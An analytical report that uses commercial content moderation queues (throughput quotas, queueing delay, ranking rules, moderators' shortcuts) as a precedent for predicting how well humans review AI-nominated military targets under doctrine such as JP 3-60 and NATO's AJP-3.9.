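# What Content Moderation Queues Predict About Human Review of AI-Nominated Military Targets

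## Two review queues: flagged posts and nominated targets

Content moderation means checking posts against an online service's rules and removing or limiting those that break them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software screens them first and passes the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Armed forces have begun to use a similar sequence. Software searches images, communications and databases for people, objects or places that may be military targets, and a person then confirms or rejects each candidate.

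The moderation queues are older than the military ones, and regulators, researchers and the reviewers themselves have described them in some detail. Much less is public about the military queues. The moderation queues could serve as a guide to them, but how good a guide depends on the details of both.

In this report, a *flag* is a mark that software puts on an item that probably meets some definition, such as that of a rule violation. A *nomination* is a person, object or place that software proposes as a military target and that still needs approval. A *reviewer* is the person who confirms or rejects a flag or nomination, and a *queue* is the ordered list of items waiting for a reviewer.

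### The life of a flagged post

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, described the usual moderation sequence in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), after two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. The description is simplified, and individual services may not match it exactly.

Suppose someone uploads a video with an offensive word in the caption. Software first compares the file with databases of known prohibited material, a step that matters most for images of child abuse. It finds no match, and the video goes live, typically within seconds. A classifier, which is software trained on earlier human decisions to recognise a kind of violation, then examines the video. Its output usually includes a level of confidence, and if that is high enough, the platform may delete the post with no person involved. How often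 this happens depends heavily on the rule. Ofcom notes that at Pinterest, fully automated tools made 99% of the removals for spam in the last quarter of 2022, and 3% of those for self-harm.

Our video gets a middling score, so the software flags it and sends it to the queue. Other users may report it too, though reports now matter less on the bigger services. According to YouTube's figures for early 2023, automated flagging was the first to detect 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed. That share may have changed since. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would cut back automated detection (Blackwell 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*).

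While the video waits, it may stay visible, perhaps lower in people's feeds. Machines have already made several choices by the time a reviewer opens it. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, identifies two: which posts look suspect, and which of those go to a person instead of straight to removal. The mathematical model in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) also includes the choice of which waiting item the next free reviewer will see.

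The reviewer, who may work for the platform or a subcontractor, compares the post with a written policy. The published rules are often too short for hard cases, so some services write longer internal guidelines with definitions, exceptions and examples. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook's AI researchers, gives the example of a bloody body, which a platform would probably forbid but might allow in a birth scene. Derogatory words are similar, since the group they once insulted may have adopted them. So the reviewer can't decide from the ugly word in the caption alone and has to guess at intent. According to Blackwell, who summarises earlier research, moderators make such decisions in seconds, hundreds of times a day, from frequently changing policies that they must memorise.

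The reviewer then leaves the video up, removes it, or passes it to a more senior colleague. Removal may also lead to the author's suspension, and illegal material may be referred to the police. In the workflow that Halevy and colleagues describe, several reviewers must agree to a removal, but Ofcom's outline doesn't include this requirement.

If the video comes down, its author can normally appeal. Moderators look again and either uphold the removal or restore the post. Some services also let people appeal a decision to leave something up.

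### From nomination to strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. It divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of available capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, also has a six-phase cycle, and its system of lists makes it fairly easy to see where a candidate target stands at any moment.

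The word "nominate" could mislead here because, in American doctrine, component commanders, such as those in charge of air, land or sea forces, nominate targets, and analytical reasoning supports each nomination. A nomination by software comes earlier in the process and contains less than a commander's nomination.

Targeting software can combine phone data, drone images and old intelligence reports. It may score a person for likeness to known fighters, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did, or detect an object in imagery, as the American Maven system does. An analyst then opens the result and confirms or rejects it, much as a content moderator reviews a flagged post.

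Under NATO doctrine, a confirmed candidate is still an entity in development, and analysts have to establish its identification, location, function, significance and description. It sits on a candidate target list, which holds unvalidated entries. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. Operations staff then validate the target by checking whether it is consistent with the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The board that validates targets is normally chaired by the commander and includes a legal adviser.

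A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how or when forces may attack it. The order to engage comes with a separate document, the joint prioritised target list, which the commander approves, so being on either of the first two lists does not authorise an attack.

The attack itself requires further checks. Positive identification requires reasonable certainty that the target, as defined by its location and function, is a valid military objective. Staff estimate collateral damage, the likely unintended casualties and destruction. Before any engagement, a legal assessment must cover distinction (whether the target is a military objective) and proportionality (whether the harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain). Finally, a commander with engagement authority must approve the attack.

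Confirming a nomination and authorising a strike are separate judgements. The analyst who confirms a nomination judges that the software has probably identified the target correctly, while the commander who authorises a strike judges that attacking it now, with this weapon, is lawful and worth the expected harm to civilians. The analyst can be right that the target is a fighter and the commander wrong to authorise the strike, for example if the fighter is lying in a crowded hospital ward.

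Defenders of Israel's practice rely on this distinction. Sharma (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, cites Israeli academics who call the use of such tools "very preliminary" in creating a target. They report that a room of legal officers, operational advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers then decides whether to engage. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE likewise describes the AI systems as used only in an early intelligence phase, before corroboration and legal review. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Sharma is unpersuaded and concludes that the military made its first wave of targeting decisions in Gaza in great haste.

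Doctrine and official procedure set out what should happen, but they are rather weak evidence of what does happen. The chain can also be much shorter than the full version above. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, and NATO accepts that engaging time-sensitive targets may carry more risk. Software has begun to help with the later steps too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches for protected sites near a target. The user chooses the search radius, the data sets and the number of checks, and the standard no-strike data can be out of date. A later check is most likely to catch an earlier mistake when it uses different information, because a lawyer who reads the same file as the analyst will tend to accept the file's errors.

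A reviewer's decision on a post usually takes effect at once and can be appealed afterwards. Because deaths can't be reversed on appeal, nearly all the checking of a nominated target has to happen before the strike.

### How a flag can be wrong

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that meet the definition. If 80 of 100 flagged posts break the rule, precision is 80%. The other 20 are *wrong flags*, such as a birth photograph that software marked as gore. The *base rate* is the share of all examined items that meet the definition, such as one post in a thousand.

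Precision depends on the base rate, often dramatically. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of true cases that the software flags (its recall) and *f* for the share of innocent items that it flags anyway. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If one item in ten is a true case, software that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent items has a precision of about 91%, meaning that about 91% of its flags are correct. If one item in a thousand is a true case, the same software's precision falls to about 8%, and reviewers see about eleven wrong flags for every correct one. A claim that a system is "90% accurate" is close to useless unless the reader knows which of these shares the 90% refers to.

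Halevy and colleagues describe some moderation violations, child abuse and trafficking, as relatively rare, and others, hate speech and nudity, as relatively frequent. They also argue that platforms must tune their software towards recall, because a missed violation can do severe harm, and then rely on reviewers to make the final decisions. Software tuned this way can be expected to flag some posts wrongly, and the reviewer's job is to reject those flags.

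One of two things that can stop this from working is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An analyst shows automation bias by confirming "weapon" because the software marked it, despite seeing that the long object in the picture is a farm tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of military target identification, divides the resulting errors into commission (acting on wrong guidance) and omission (failing to act because no alert came). Someone who works only from a queue is mainly exposed to errors of commission, since items the software missed never reach the queue.

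Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct output, so more disagreement with the machine does not necessarily mean better review. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

The other is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving machine outputs without an independent check that could lead to rejection. A border officer who searches every passenger a computer picks out, regardless of the officer's own judgment, is rubber-stamping. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system built this way "quasi-automation". Automation bias can cause rubber-stamping, but so can a shortage of time or a boss who doesn't want rejections.

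Wagner treats very rare disagreement with the machine as a strong sign that the human has too little agency. This seems hasty, because if 98% of the flags are correct, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of them, and a careless one might too. To tell them apart, we need to know whether each reviewer rejects the wrong flags.

### What an argument from precedent needs

This report compares the two queues on four measures. Time per item is how long a reviewer takes to decide after opening an item. Audited accuracy is how often a second person, checking a sample of the reviewer's decisions, agrees with them. Agreement between reviewers is how often two people reach the same answer when they judge the same item independently, which is worth measuring separately from accuracy because both can be wrong. Harm to reviewers is the work's effect on their health.

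A finding about moderation supports a prediction about targeting when the two share the features that cause the finding. Similar subject matter counts only if it is one of those features. For instance, both queues may contain footage of people dying. If exposure to such footage harms moderators, that similarity is a reason to expect harm to target reviewers too. It is little help in predicting seconds per item, which probably depends more on how many items arrive and how many people are available to review them. Moderation might therefore be a good precedent for one of the four measures and a poor one for another.

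Even if the two queues share a cause, it may not have the same effect in both, because something present only in target review may block it. For example, a real second review might catch what a hurried first one let through. There must also be some reason to think the supposed cause is the actual one. Commercial moderators often face low pay, demanding performance standards and disturbing material all at once, so observing them at work cannot easily show which of these causes which effects. Experiments that vary one feature at a time can help.

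No published work seems to compare content moderation with military targeting at length. Wagner comes closest. He discusses Facebook's moderators alongside border police and the drivers of partly self-driving cars, but mentions weapons only in passing. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, discusses people who work with algorithms in settings "from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics".

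Wagner lists seven features that separate a real decision from a rubber stamp: the time the person has, their qualifications, how much legal liability they bear, the support they get, whether they must adapt to the system or it adapts to them, their access to the relevant information, and whether they have and use the authority to change the outcome. He doesn't test these criteria, but they are a sensible first list of causes to look for, and none is specific to the kind of item under review.

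The two queues may differ most in the reviewer's access to information. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. When software produces a discrete score on a well-defined task, a person can judge whether the score makes sense given what else they know. If the software carries out the analysis itself, the person has to trust the analysis or redo it, and redoing it uses up the time the software was supposed to save. A moderator can usually see the post being judged, even if its author's intent is hidden. An analyst confirming a nominated person has only data about them, and must go back to the underlying intelligence to check the claim properly.

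## How volume and staffing set the seconds available

A reviewer with the right information still needs time to use it. The time available depends mainly on the size of the queue and the size of the team, neither of which reviewers control.

### The basic sum

If a team has to decide every item in its queue, then

seconds per item = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ items.

A moderator's *throughput target* is the number of items they have to decide in a set period. A target of 1,500 items per eight-hour shift leaves 19.2 seconds per item, or 16.8 if the shift includes an hour of breaks. Some moderators have described loads of this size in interviews. In those seconds, the moderator has to load the post, look at it, remember the relevant policy and enter a decision.

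Not every moderator works at this pace. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier report of 600 to 800 items a day, which allows 36 to 48 seconds each over eight hours. In the paper's own simulation of hate speech review on Twitter, three people judge each tweet independently, because people often disagree about what counts as hateful. At 100 tweets an hour, one moderator can make 800 judgements in a day, enough to settle only about 267 tweets. Reviewing every item twice takes as much reviewer time as doubling the queue.

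The figure of 16.8 seconds per item is only an average. *QUEST*, a 2021 paper by Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, data scientists at Facebook, reports that *handling time* there, the time from opening an item to deciding it, ranged from a few seconds to many minutes. A moderator with an average of 16.8 seconds per item who spends five minutes on a difficult video has used the time allotted to nearly 18 items, and must make it up by deciding other items faster.

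### Why a nearly full queue slows down so much

*Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' available time spent reviewing items. If our moderator has 16.8 seconds available per item and the average item takes 16, utilisation is about 95%, which leaves about 5% of the time free.

Flags come in bursts and take different amounts of time to review, so a team needs more capacity than the average load requires. Reviewers can't save the idle time from an empty queue for the next burst. After a burst, the team can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, so a team with half as much spare capacity needs about twice as long to recover.

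The simplest model of this has one reviewer, random arrivals and randomly varying handling times. Write *S* for the average handling time, *ρ* for utilisation and *T* for the average time an item spends in the system, waiting and handling included. A new item finds some others ahead of it, on average as many as arrive during a time *T*. Each of those takes *S* seconds to clear, so together they take *ρT*. The new item then needs its own *S* seconds. Therefore *T* = *S* + *ρT*, which rearranges to

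time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation).

For our moderator, *T* is 336 seconds, or nearly six minutes for a 16-second decision. If the average handling time increases by half a second, utilisation rises to about 98% and *T* to 924 seconds, more than 15 minutes. At 100% utilisation the formula gives no finite value, and the queue tends to grow for as long as the load lasts.

A team that shares one queue does better than this, because each item goes to whoever is free first. The steep climb still occurs, but it begins closer to full load. Platforms don't always share queues, however. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, treat each reviewer as a separate queue running near capacity, on the grounds that platforms commonly assign posts to reviewers at random to even out the mental workload.

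Outsiders can easily confuse turnaround time with handling time, which is the time a reviewer spends on a case. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a trade association for people who work in moderation, notes that most of the time between a report and a decision is usually spent in the queue, so someone who waits a day for an answer may have received 16 seconds of attention.

### Facebook's simulation

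Facebook's queues violate most assumptions behind such formulas. Arrivals and staffing vary through the day, there are often too few reviewers, and jobs move from one queue to another. Makhijani and colleagues therefore built a simulator, QUEST, which replays historical jobs through a model of the review system. Each job has its arrival time, classifier score, recorded handling time and actual label. Simulated reviewers log in and out on historical schedules and take the highest-priority job that matches their skills, such as the languages they know.

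In one of their examples, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while those in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. A manager considers moving queue B to Texas, perhaps because the time zone suits it better. Texas has 1,660 reviewer hours available either way. The move raises its workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and its utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround rises from 189 seconds to 1,343, roughly seven times as long.

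The increase happens because slack falls from 59 hours to 7. The single-reviewer formula would predict about an eightfold increase, which is surprisingly close to the simulation's result. Makhijani and colleagues disguised the numbers on their charts to protect company data and describe them as merely directional. It isn't clear whether the same is true of the table that contains these results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

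QUEST can't show whether overloaded reviewers make more mistakes. It takes handling times and labels from the historical record, and it keeps the distribution of handling times roughly the same when it adds or removes jobs. A simulated reviewer at 99.6% utilisation is therefore as fast and as accurate as one at 96.4%, and the extra load only makes jobs wait longer. In a real office, reviewers would probably also rush some of their decisions. Makhijani and colleagues list improved accuracy among the things a manager would want to know about before moving queue B, and claim that a simulation can readily answer such questions, but they report only hours, utilisation and turnaround.

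Other models have the same gap. When Tonneau and colleagues double the review rate from 100 to 200 tweets an hour, the number of moderators needed to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets halves, from 21,665 to 10,832. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, explicitly assume that human reviewers label every comment correctly. This is a reasonable simplification for planning a workforce, but it means that none of these models is evidence about whether or how speed affects accuracy.

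### Four ways to clear a backlog

If 336 seconds is too slow, a manager can hire more reviewers, raise the flagging threshold so fewer items arrive, have reviewers spend less time on each item, or let software decide some flags alone. In the single-reviewer formula, a 10% change has about the same effect on delay whichever option the manager chooses.

| Change | Utilisation | Average time in system | Likely source of new errors |
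|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 336 s | – |
| A tenth more reviewers | 86.6% | 119 s | Inexperienced staff |
| A tenth fewer flags | 85.7% | 112 s | Violations that nobody reviews |
| A tenth less time per item | 85.7% | 101 s | Haste, if haste causes mistakes |
| Software decides a tenth of flags | 85.7% | 112 s | The software's own mistakes |

Asking for quicker reviews improves turnaround slightly more than hiring does, and it costs nothing up front. So a manager who looks only at turnaround has little reason to prefer hiring, the most expensive option.

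Hiring more reviewers lets people review every flag without spending less time on each. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators can prevent most engagement with German hate speech, while Arabic needs at least ten times as many because of differences in tweet volume and software quality. Reviewers also aren't interchangeable, and new ones may decide differently from old ones. TSPA lists differences in training and experience among the causes of inconsistent decisions.

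**Fewer flags.** Raising the threshold means that a post needs a higher classifier score before the software flags it. Precision usually rises, because the most doubtful flags disappear, and recall falls. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and that about half of these were in the top 3.2% by classifier score. Reviewers who read only that top slice would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, and would never see the other half of the hateful tweets. (This combines averages across languages, so it is only a rough figure.)

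The missed violations leave little trace. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* points out that the software gets no corrections to learn from on posts it keeps out of the queue. Raising the threshold also raises the action rate, which is the share of closed items that lead to a removal or some other measure. According to TSPA, platforms often want a high action rate as a sign that reviewers are spending their time on things that matter. A manager could therefore report a better action rate by raising the threshold, even though more violations would be missed.

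Some ways of reducing the time spent on each item are harmless, such as keyboard shortcuts and better-placed buttons. TSPA also suggests highlighting keywords in long texts and relevant moments in videos, which helps reviewers find the evidence but might encourage automation bias by steering them towards whatever the software detected. Other methods save time by having reviewers look at less. Guidelines can set how much of a long video to watch, how far back to go in a user's history and whether to open external links. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer will get the answer wrong if the deciding detail is in the part they skip.

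Software that removes flagged posts without human review also removes those it flagged by mistake, while software that dismisses them leaves up any violations among them. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes both uses for a language model. A model that clears harmless posts from the queue needs high recall, so that most violations still reach a person. A model that decides severe cases without human review also needs high precision, and ideally should beat human raters on both measures.

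The classifiers Tonneau and colleagues tested fell far short of this standard for hate speech. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Of the top-scored 0.5% of tweets, 38% were only offensive, meaning they used abusive language without attacking a protected group. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, caught most of the hate speech only by wrongly flagging many other tweets. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed. However, the study's human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any software could score against their labels.

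One compromise is to let software make the decisions and have people check a sample. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a system that chose which posts to check by content type, views and classifier score. Errors fell as the sample grew, but each check added to the human reviewers' queue.

Automation also changes the mix of items left for people, because the software will mostly decide the easy ones, which take a person the least time. In their simulation, Lee and colleagues assume that a toxic comment about LGBTQ people takes ten times as long to review as a harmless comment. They did not measure this ratio, but hard cases surely do take longer. Removing a tenth of the flags may therefore free much less than a tenth of the work, and the savings shown for this option in the table above are too high. A throughput target based on the old average handling time would be too high for the new queue.

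### Which items come first

When flags arrive faster than the team can review them, some are never reviewed, and the order of the queue determines which. This is probably normal on large platforms. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) simulates queues in which people can review between 1% and 20% of the posts.

Facebook's system, as Makhijani and colleagues described it in 2021, grouped queues into segments by features such as severity and content type. When a reviewer became free, the system chose a segment, then a queue, then a job. Always choosing the most important segment first meant its jobs were decided sooner, but jobs in less important queues could wait indefinitely. The system could instead guarantee each segment a share of the jobs, such as 40% for the second-ranked of three segments and 60% for the other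 two together. In the simulation, strict ranking prevented more harm per hour of review when reviewers were scarce, and guaranteed shares did better when there were more reviewers.

A formula set each job's priority within a queue. One proposed version added two terms, the predicted probability that the job would need escalation and a value that grew with the job's waiting time. The second term stopped low-risk jobs from waiting forever. Giving it more weight reduced missed deadlines but slowed the handling of urgent jobs.

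The paper by Gocmen and colleagues, which they revised in August 2026, gives the most recent account of ranking. Two of its four authors work at Meta, which also helped to fund it. They list three rules:

- rank by the probability that the post breaks a rule, as LinkedIn has done;
- multiply that probability by the post's views in the last period, as Meta has done;
- multiply it by the views that the post is likely to get from now on.

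They describe all three as in practical use, but for the third they cite only Facebook's QUEST simulator. The sources for the list date from 2021 to 2023, and no platform seems to have published its current formula.

None of the three rules accounts for the value of waiting. In an example from the paper, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review one item. The text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, after which it either fades to nothing or goes viral and does 6 units in each of the next four, with equal probability. The video does more harm both in the first period (3 units against 2) and in expectation (15 against 10), so ranking by current or expected harm always picks the video. Half of those reviews go to videos that were about to fade. It's better to review the text post, wait one period,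 and then review the video only if it has gone viral.

Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a new ranking rule and tested it in a simulation that used the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos. The new rule reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules. It matched the two rules that account for views with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. However, the simulation gave each video a random probability of being a violation instead of using real violations.

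Ranking by the highest score has another weakness, at least where software acts alone on everything that people don't review. A post with a score of 0.99 is very likely a violation, so a person who reviews it will seldom change the outcome. Kivlichan and colleagues express this as

combined accuracy = software's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviews that correct an error.

If software classifies 92% of comments correctly, and people review a tenth of the comments and correct the 40% of that tenth that the software got wrong, combined accuracy is 96%. Kivlichan and colleagues found, using comments from Wikipedia and news sites, that the whole system performed better when people reviewed the comments with scores closest to 0.5. Changing the review strategy helped more than any improvement to the model.

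The advice to send only uncertain items to a person depends on the software being free to act on the rest by itself. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that if a moderator must approve every removal, reviewing a mix of uncertain and high-scoring items may work better. Every nominated target officially needs approval, so the case for sending only the uncertain ones to a person is much weaker.

Real queues don't always follow such formulas. Volunteer Reddit moderators described their habits in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). Some put reports from people ahead of automatic flags, and some took posts before comments because more people see posts. Others started with what the filter had removed, so they could quickly restore anything removed by mistake, and others cared only about emptying the queue.

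Results from Twitter suggest that ranking by harm was weak or absent. Tonneau and colleagues collected the public tweets from one day in September 2022, had native speakers label 540,000 of them, and checked five months later which were still up. About 20% of the hateful tweets were gone. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets, and those with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to be gone. Even a sample this large contains few hateful tweets, so the study could have missed a modest preference for removing the worst ones.

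Better ranking could have prevented much of the engagement with hateful tweets, but only with more moderators. When the simulation ranked tweets by hate score and early engagement, the reported number of moderators prevented only about a quarter of that engagement, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in all eight languages studied would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with 16.6% for reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets. Preventing engagement costs less because about 11% of hateful tweets attract 80% of the engagement, while two thirds attract none in their first ten minutes.

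### Extra review for selected accounts

A platform can also give some people's posts more reviewer time than others'. Meta's cross-check programme did this for politicians, celebrities, business partners and other selected users. If a first check found that one of their posts broke the rules, the post generally stayed up until further reviewers looked at it. Meta said it did this to avoid wrongly removing posts that many people would see.

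The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, published an opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It accepted that extra review can prevent mistakes, but concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. The programme also had a backlog. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, so violating posts could stay visible while they were spreading most. The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove severe violations during the extra review and staff the programme well enough to avoid a backlog.

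## What reviewers say about working under quotas

Moderators who have worked under quotas (throughput targets) mostly disagree that hurried reviewers are as accurate as those with time to spare, as workforce models such as Facebook's QUEST simulator assume. They have described the work to academics, journalists, unions and campaigners, and occasionally to courts. Their accounts are most useful for learning how many items managers ask for and what moderators do to get through them.

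### How many items, and how fast

In 2017 Christopher Gray began moderating Facebook posts in Dublin for a contractor called CPL. Barrett (2020) interviewed him and several other former moderators for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's business school. Gray said his team leaders set a daily "game plan" that allowed 30 to 60 seconds per post, or 600 to 800 posts in an eight-hour shift. When the queue backed up, he would get through 1,000.

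Nine moderators at Teleperformance, TikTok's contractor in Colombia, spoke anonymously to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). Several had targets of 900 to 1,000 videos a day. One of them, under the name Álvaro, said he had about 15 seconds to view each video.

The highest quota was in India, where moderators routinely received around 1,500 items per shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a press release about research by one of its doctoral students. A moderator in Colombia, whose employer worked for Meta and for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reported the shortest handling time, 7 to 12 seconds. An investigator from the labour rights group Equidem quotes him in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) mentions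 targets that sometimes left 20 seconds for a video. Foxglove is a campaign group that was preparing a lawsuit over conditions in Ghana.

The newest account, *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), is from London, where TikTok employed its moderators directly. It is based on interviews with eleven current and former TikTok workers, held before the company's layoffs of August 2025. Their target was 1,000 videos a day at first and later 172 an hour.

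The fifth column of the table below is the shift length divided by the quota, assuming eight working hours except for TikTok in Colombia, where Álvaro worked seven hours plus breaks. Most dates from 2022 on are publication dates.

| Date | Platform (employer), country | Reported quota | Reported time per item | Shift ÷ quota | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–18 | Facebook (CPL), Ireland, posts from former Soviet republics | 60–80 a day, later 350 | – | 6–8 min, later 82 s | Barrett |
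| From 2017 | Facebook (CPL), Ireland, pornography | 600–800 a shift | 30–60 s | 36–48 s | Barrett |
| About 2020 | TikTok (in-house), UK | 1,000 a day | – | 29 s | Gebrekidan |
| 2022 | TikTok (Teleperformance), Colombia | 900–1,000 a day | About 15 s | 25–28 s | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| 2022 | The same, longer videos | 200–250 a shift | – | 101–126 s | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
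| 2025 | Unnamed platforms, India | About 1,500 a shift | 15–20 s | 19 s | University of Queensland |
| 2025 | Meta (Majorel), Ghana | – | Sometimes 20 s | – | Foxglove |
| 2025 | Meta and ByteDance (unnamed contractor), Colombia | 700–1,000 a shift | 7–12 s | 29–41 s | IHRB |
| By 2025 | TikTok (in-house), UK | 172 an hour | – | 21 s | Gebrekidan |

The Colombian figures are inconsistent. A moderator who spent 12 seconds on each of 1,000 cases would finish in three hours and 20 minutes, far short of a working day. The moderators may have been quoting only the time they had to look at an item, excluding the time to load it and choose a policy, or somebody may have misremembered. The quota is probably more reliable, because managers track it and base pay on it. Based on the quotas, reviewers in the fast queues had roughly 20 to 50 seconds per item on average, and the 7-second figure should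 carry little weight.

Moderators in London had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed, and had a minute to check the guidelines. But 172 videos an hour allows about 21 seconds for each, enough to watch at most 42 seconds of footage at double speed, with no time left to think. So either the minute was a maximum they seldom used, or most videos were very short. Gebrekidan's report also gives TikTok 22 billion users in one sentence and 2.2 billion in another, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 172.

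How hard a quota is depends on the material. Valera Zaicev, who also worked for CPL in Dublin, reviewed possible threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics, in several languages. His first target was 60 to 80 posts a day. After CPL moved him to another building, the target rose to 350, and he told Barrett that quality fell as a result. He still had 82 seconds per post, more than Gray ever had.

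After the move to the second building, Zaicev also could no longer ask Facebook employees who knew the region. He said his supervisors there didn't know the slurs or the terrorist organisations. The drop in quality may have come from the higher quota, the lost advice, or both, and his account doesn't show which.

Facebook denied that there were quotas. It told Barrett that its contractors don't enforce them and encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need. The executive in charge of outsourced moderation also said that the contractors, not Facebook, handle day-to-day management. If CPL's team leaders set the game plans themselves, both statements could be sincere and Gray's account still accurate. CPL declined to discuss its work for Facebook.

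### What happens to people who miss the target

Teleperformance gave Álvaro a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" after he got through only 700 videos in a shift. A moderator with such a notice could not receive that month's bonus, which was worth up to a quarter of a moderator's salary. Elsewhere, bonuses could make up 70% of total pay, according to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). One worker in Ghana put his at 72%. Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers for the report.

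TikTok's London moderators described competing with each other for bonuses. Someone who did 0.2% better than a colleague might get a bonus that the colleague missed. This kind of quota rises whenever other people speed up.

TikTok also scored each London moderator's utilisation, which mainly discourages them from stopping work. One moderator said that even a trip to the toilet lowered the score, and that meetings and wellness sessions didn't count towards it.

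Employers also audit a sample of decisions and set accuracy targets, usually between 90% and 98%, so reviewers who guess to save time risk missing those targets. They therefore need a way of working that is quick and still looks right to an auditor.

### Shortcuts among moderators in India

The best description of how moderators do this is *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), a study in *New Media & Society* based on interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. Chatterjee also watched some of them work over a shared screen. These are the moderators in the table who reviewed about 1,500 items per shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each. They reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East after training the researchers call vague, and their employers expected at least 95% accuracy.

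Chatterjee and colleagues identify four mental processes behind a moderator's decision: pattern recognition, personal perception, knowledge shared with co-workers, and "process optimization", which roughly means finding the quickest way through. They conclude that decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". A moderator settles on a reading that seems good enough, and another moderator, or the same one on another day, may read a similar post differently.

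Quotas lead reviewers to take several shortcuts. The simplest is to do the quick items first and leave the complicated ones. Chatterjee watched moderators do this.

Moderators may also avoid an action because it takes more steps. Platforms can remove a post or demote it, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), an article for general readers, describes a 28-year-old audio moderator whose system took two steps to remove a post or end a live stream and four to demote. She told the researchers that demotion took too long for her ever to recommend it, so she skipped the items flagged for it. Impersonations and similar posts often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them.

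Two extra steps sound trivial, but suppose each takes two seconds. A moderator who demotes 300 posts in a shift then spends 20 minutes more than one who removes them, and in 20 minutes she could have reviewed about 60 other posts. (The two seconds are made up. The researchers counted steps and did not time them.)

According to the University of Queensland's press release, the same design had a different result on some platforms, where moderators tended to remove posts they should have demoted. So the extra steps led moderators to leave up some posts that should have been less visible and to take down others that should have stayed, and both errors save the moderator time.

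This may also explain why Zaicev's experience at Facebook seems to show the opposite. He said moderators under pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. Facebook's moderators had to choose a reason for each decision from a long menu, and auditors counted a wrong reason as an error even if the decision was right. If ignoring a post was quicker or safer there, hurried moderators would have ignored more posts. This is a guess, but it fits both accounts better than a general rule that haste makes people delete too much or too little.

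Another shortcut is to follow the software's cues mechanically, which the researchers found that moderators with tight deadlines frequently did. One supervisor told a text and image moderator to delete every word on a profile that the software had highlighted in yellow. Over the shared screen, Chatterjee watched her do so without considering the context. The tools had often separated the item from its conversation anyway, so much of the context was missing.

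The yellow-word case looks more like rubber-stamping on instruction than automation bias. The moderator may have known that some of the words were harmless. Giving her 60 seconds instead of 20 would change little as long as her supervisor wanted every yellow word gone.

Over time the moderators also reduced the guidelines to personal lists of "dos and don'ts", which covered clear violations they could remember. These lists work well for the posts they cover, but they are least likely to cover the hard cases, which are the main reason for having a person in the queue.

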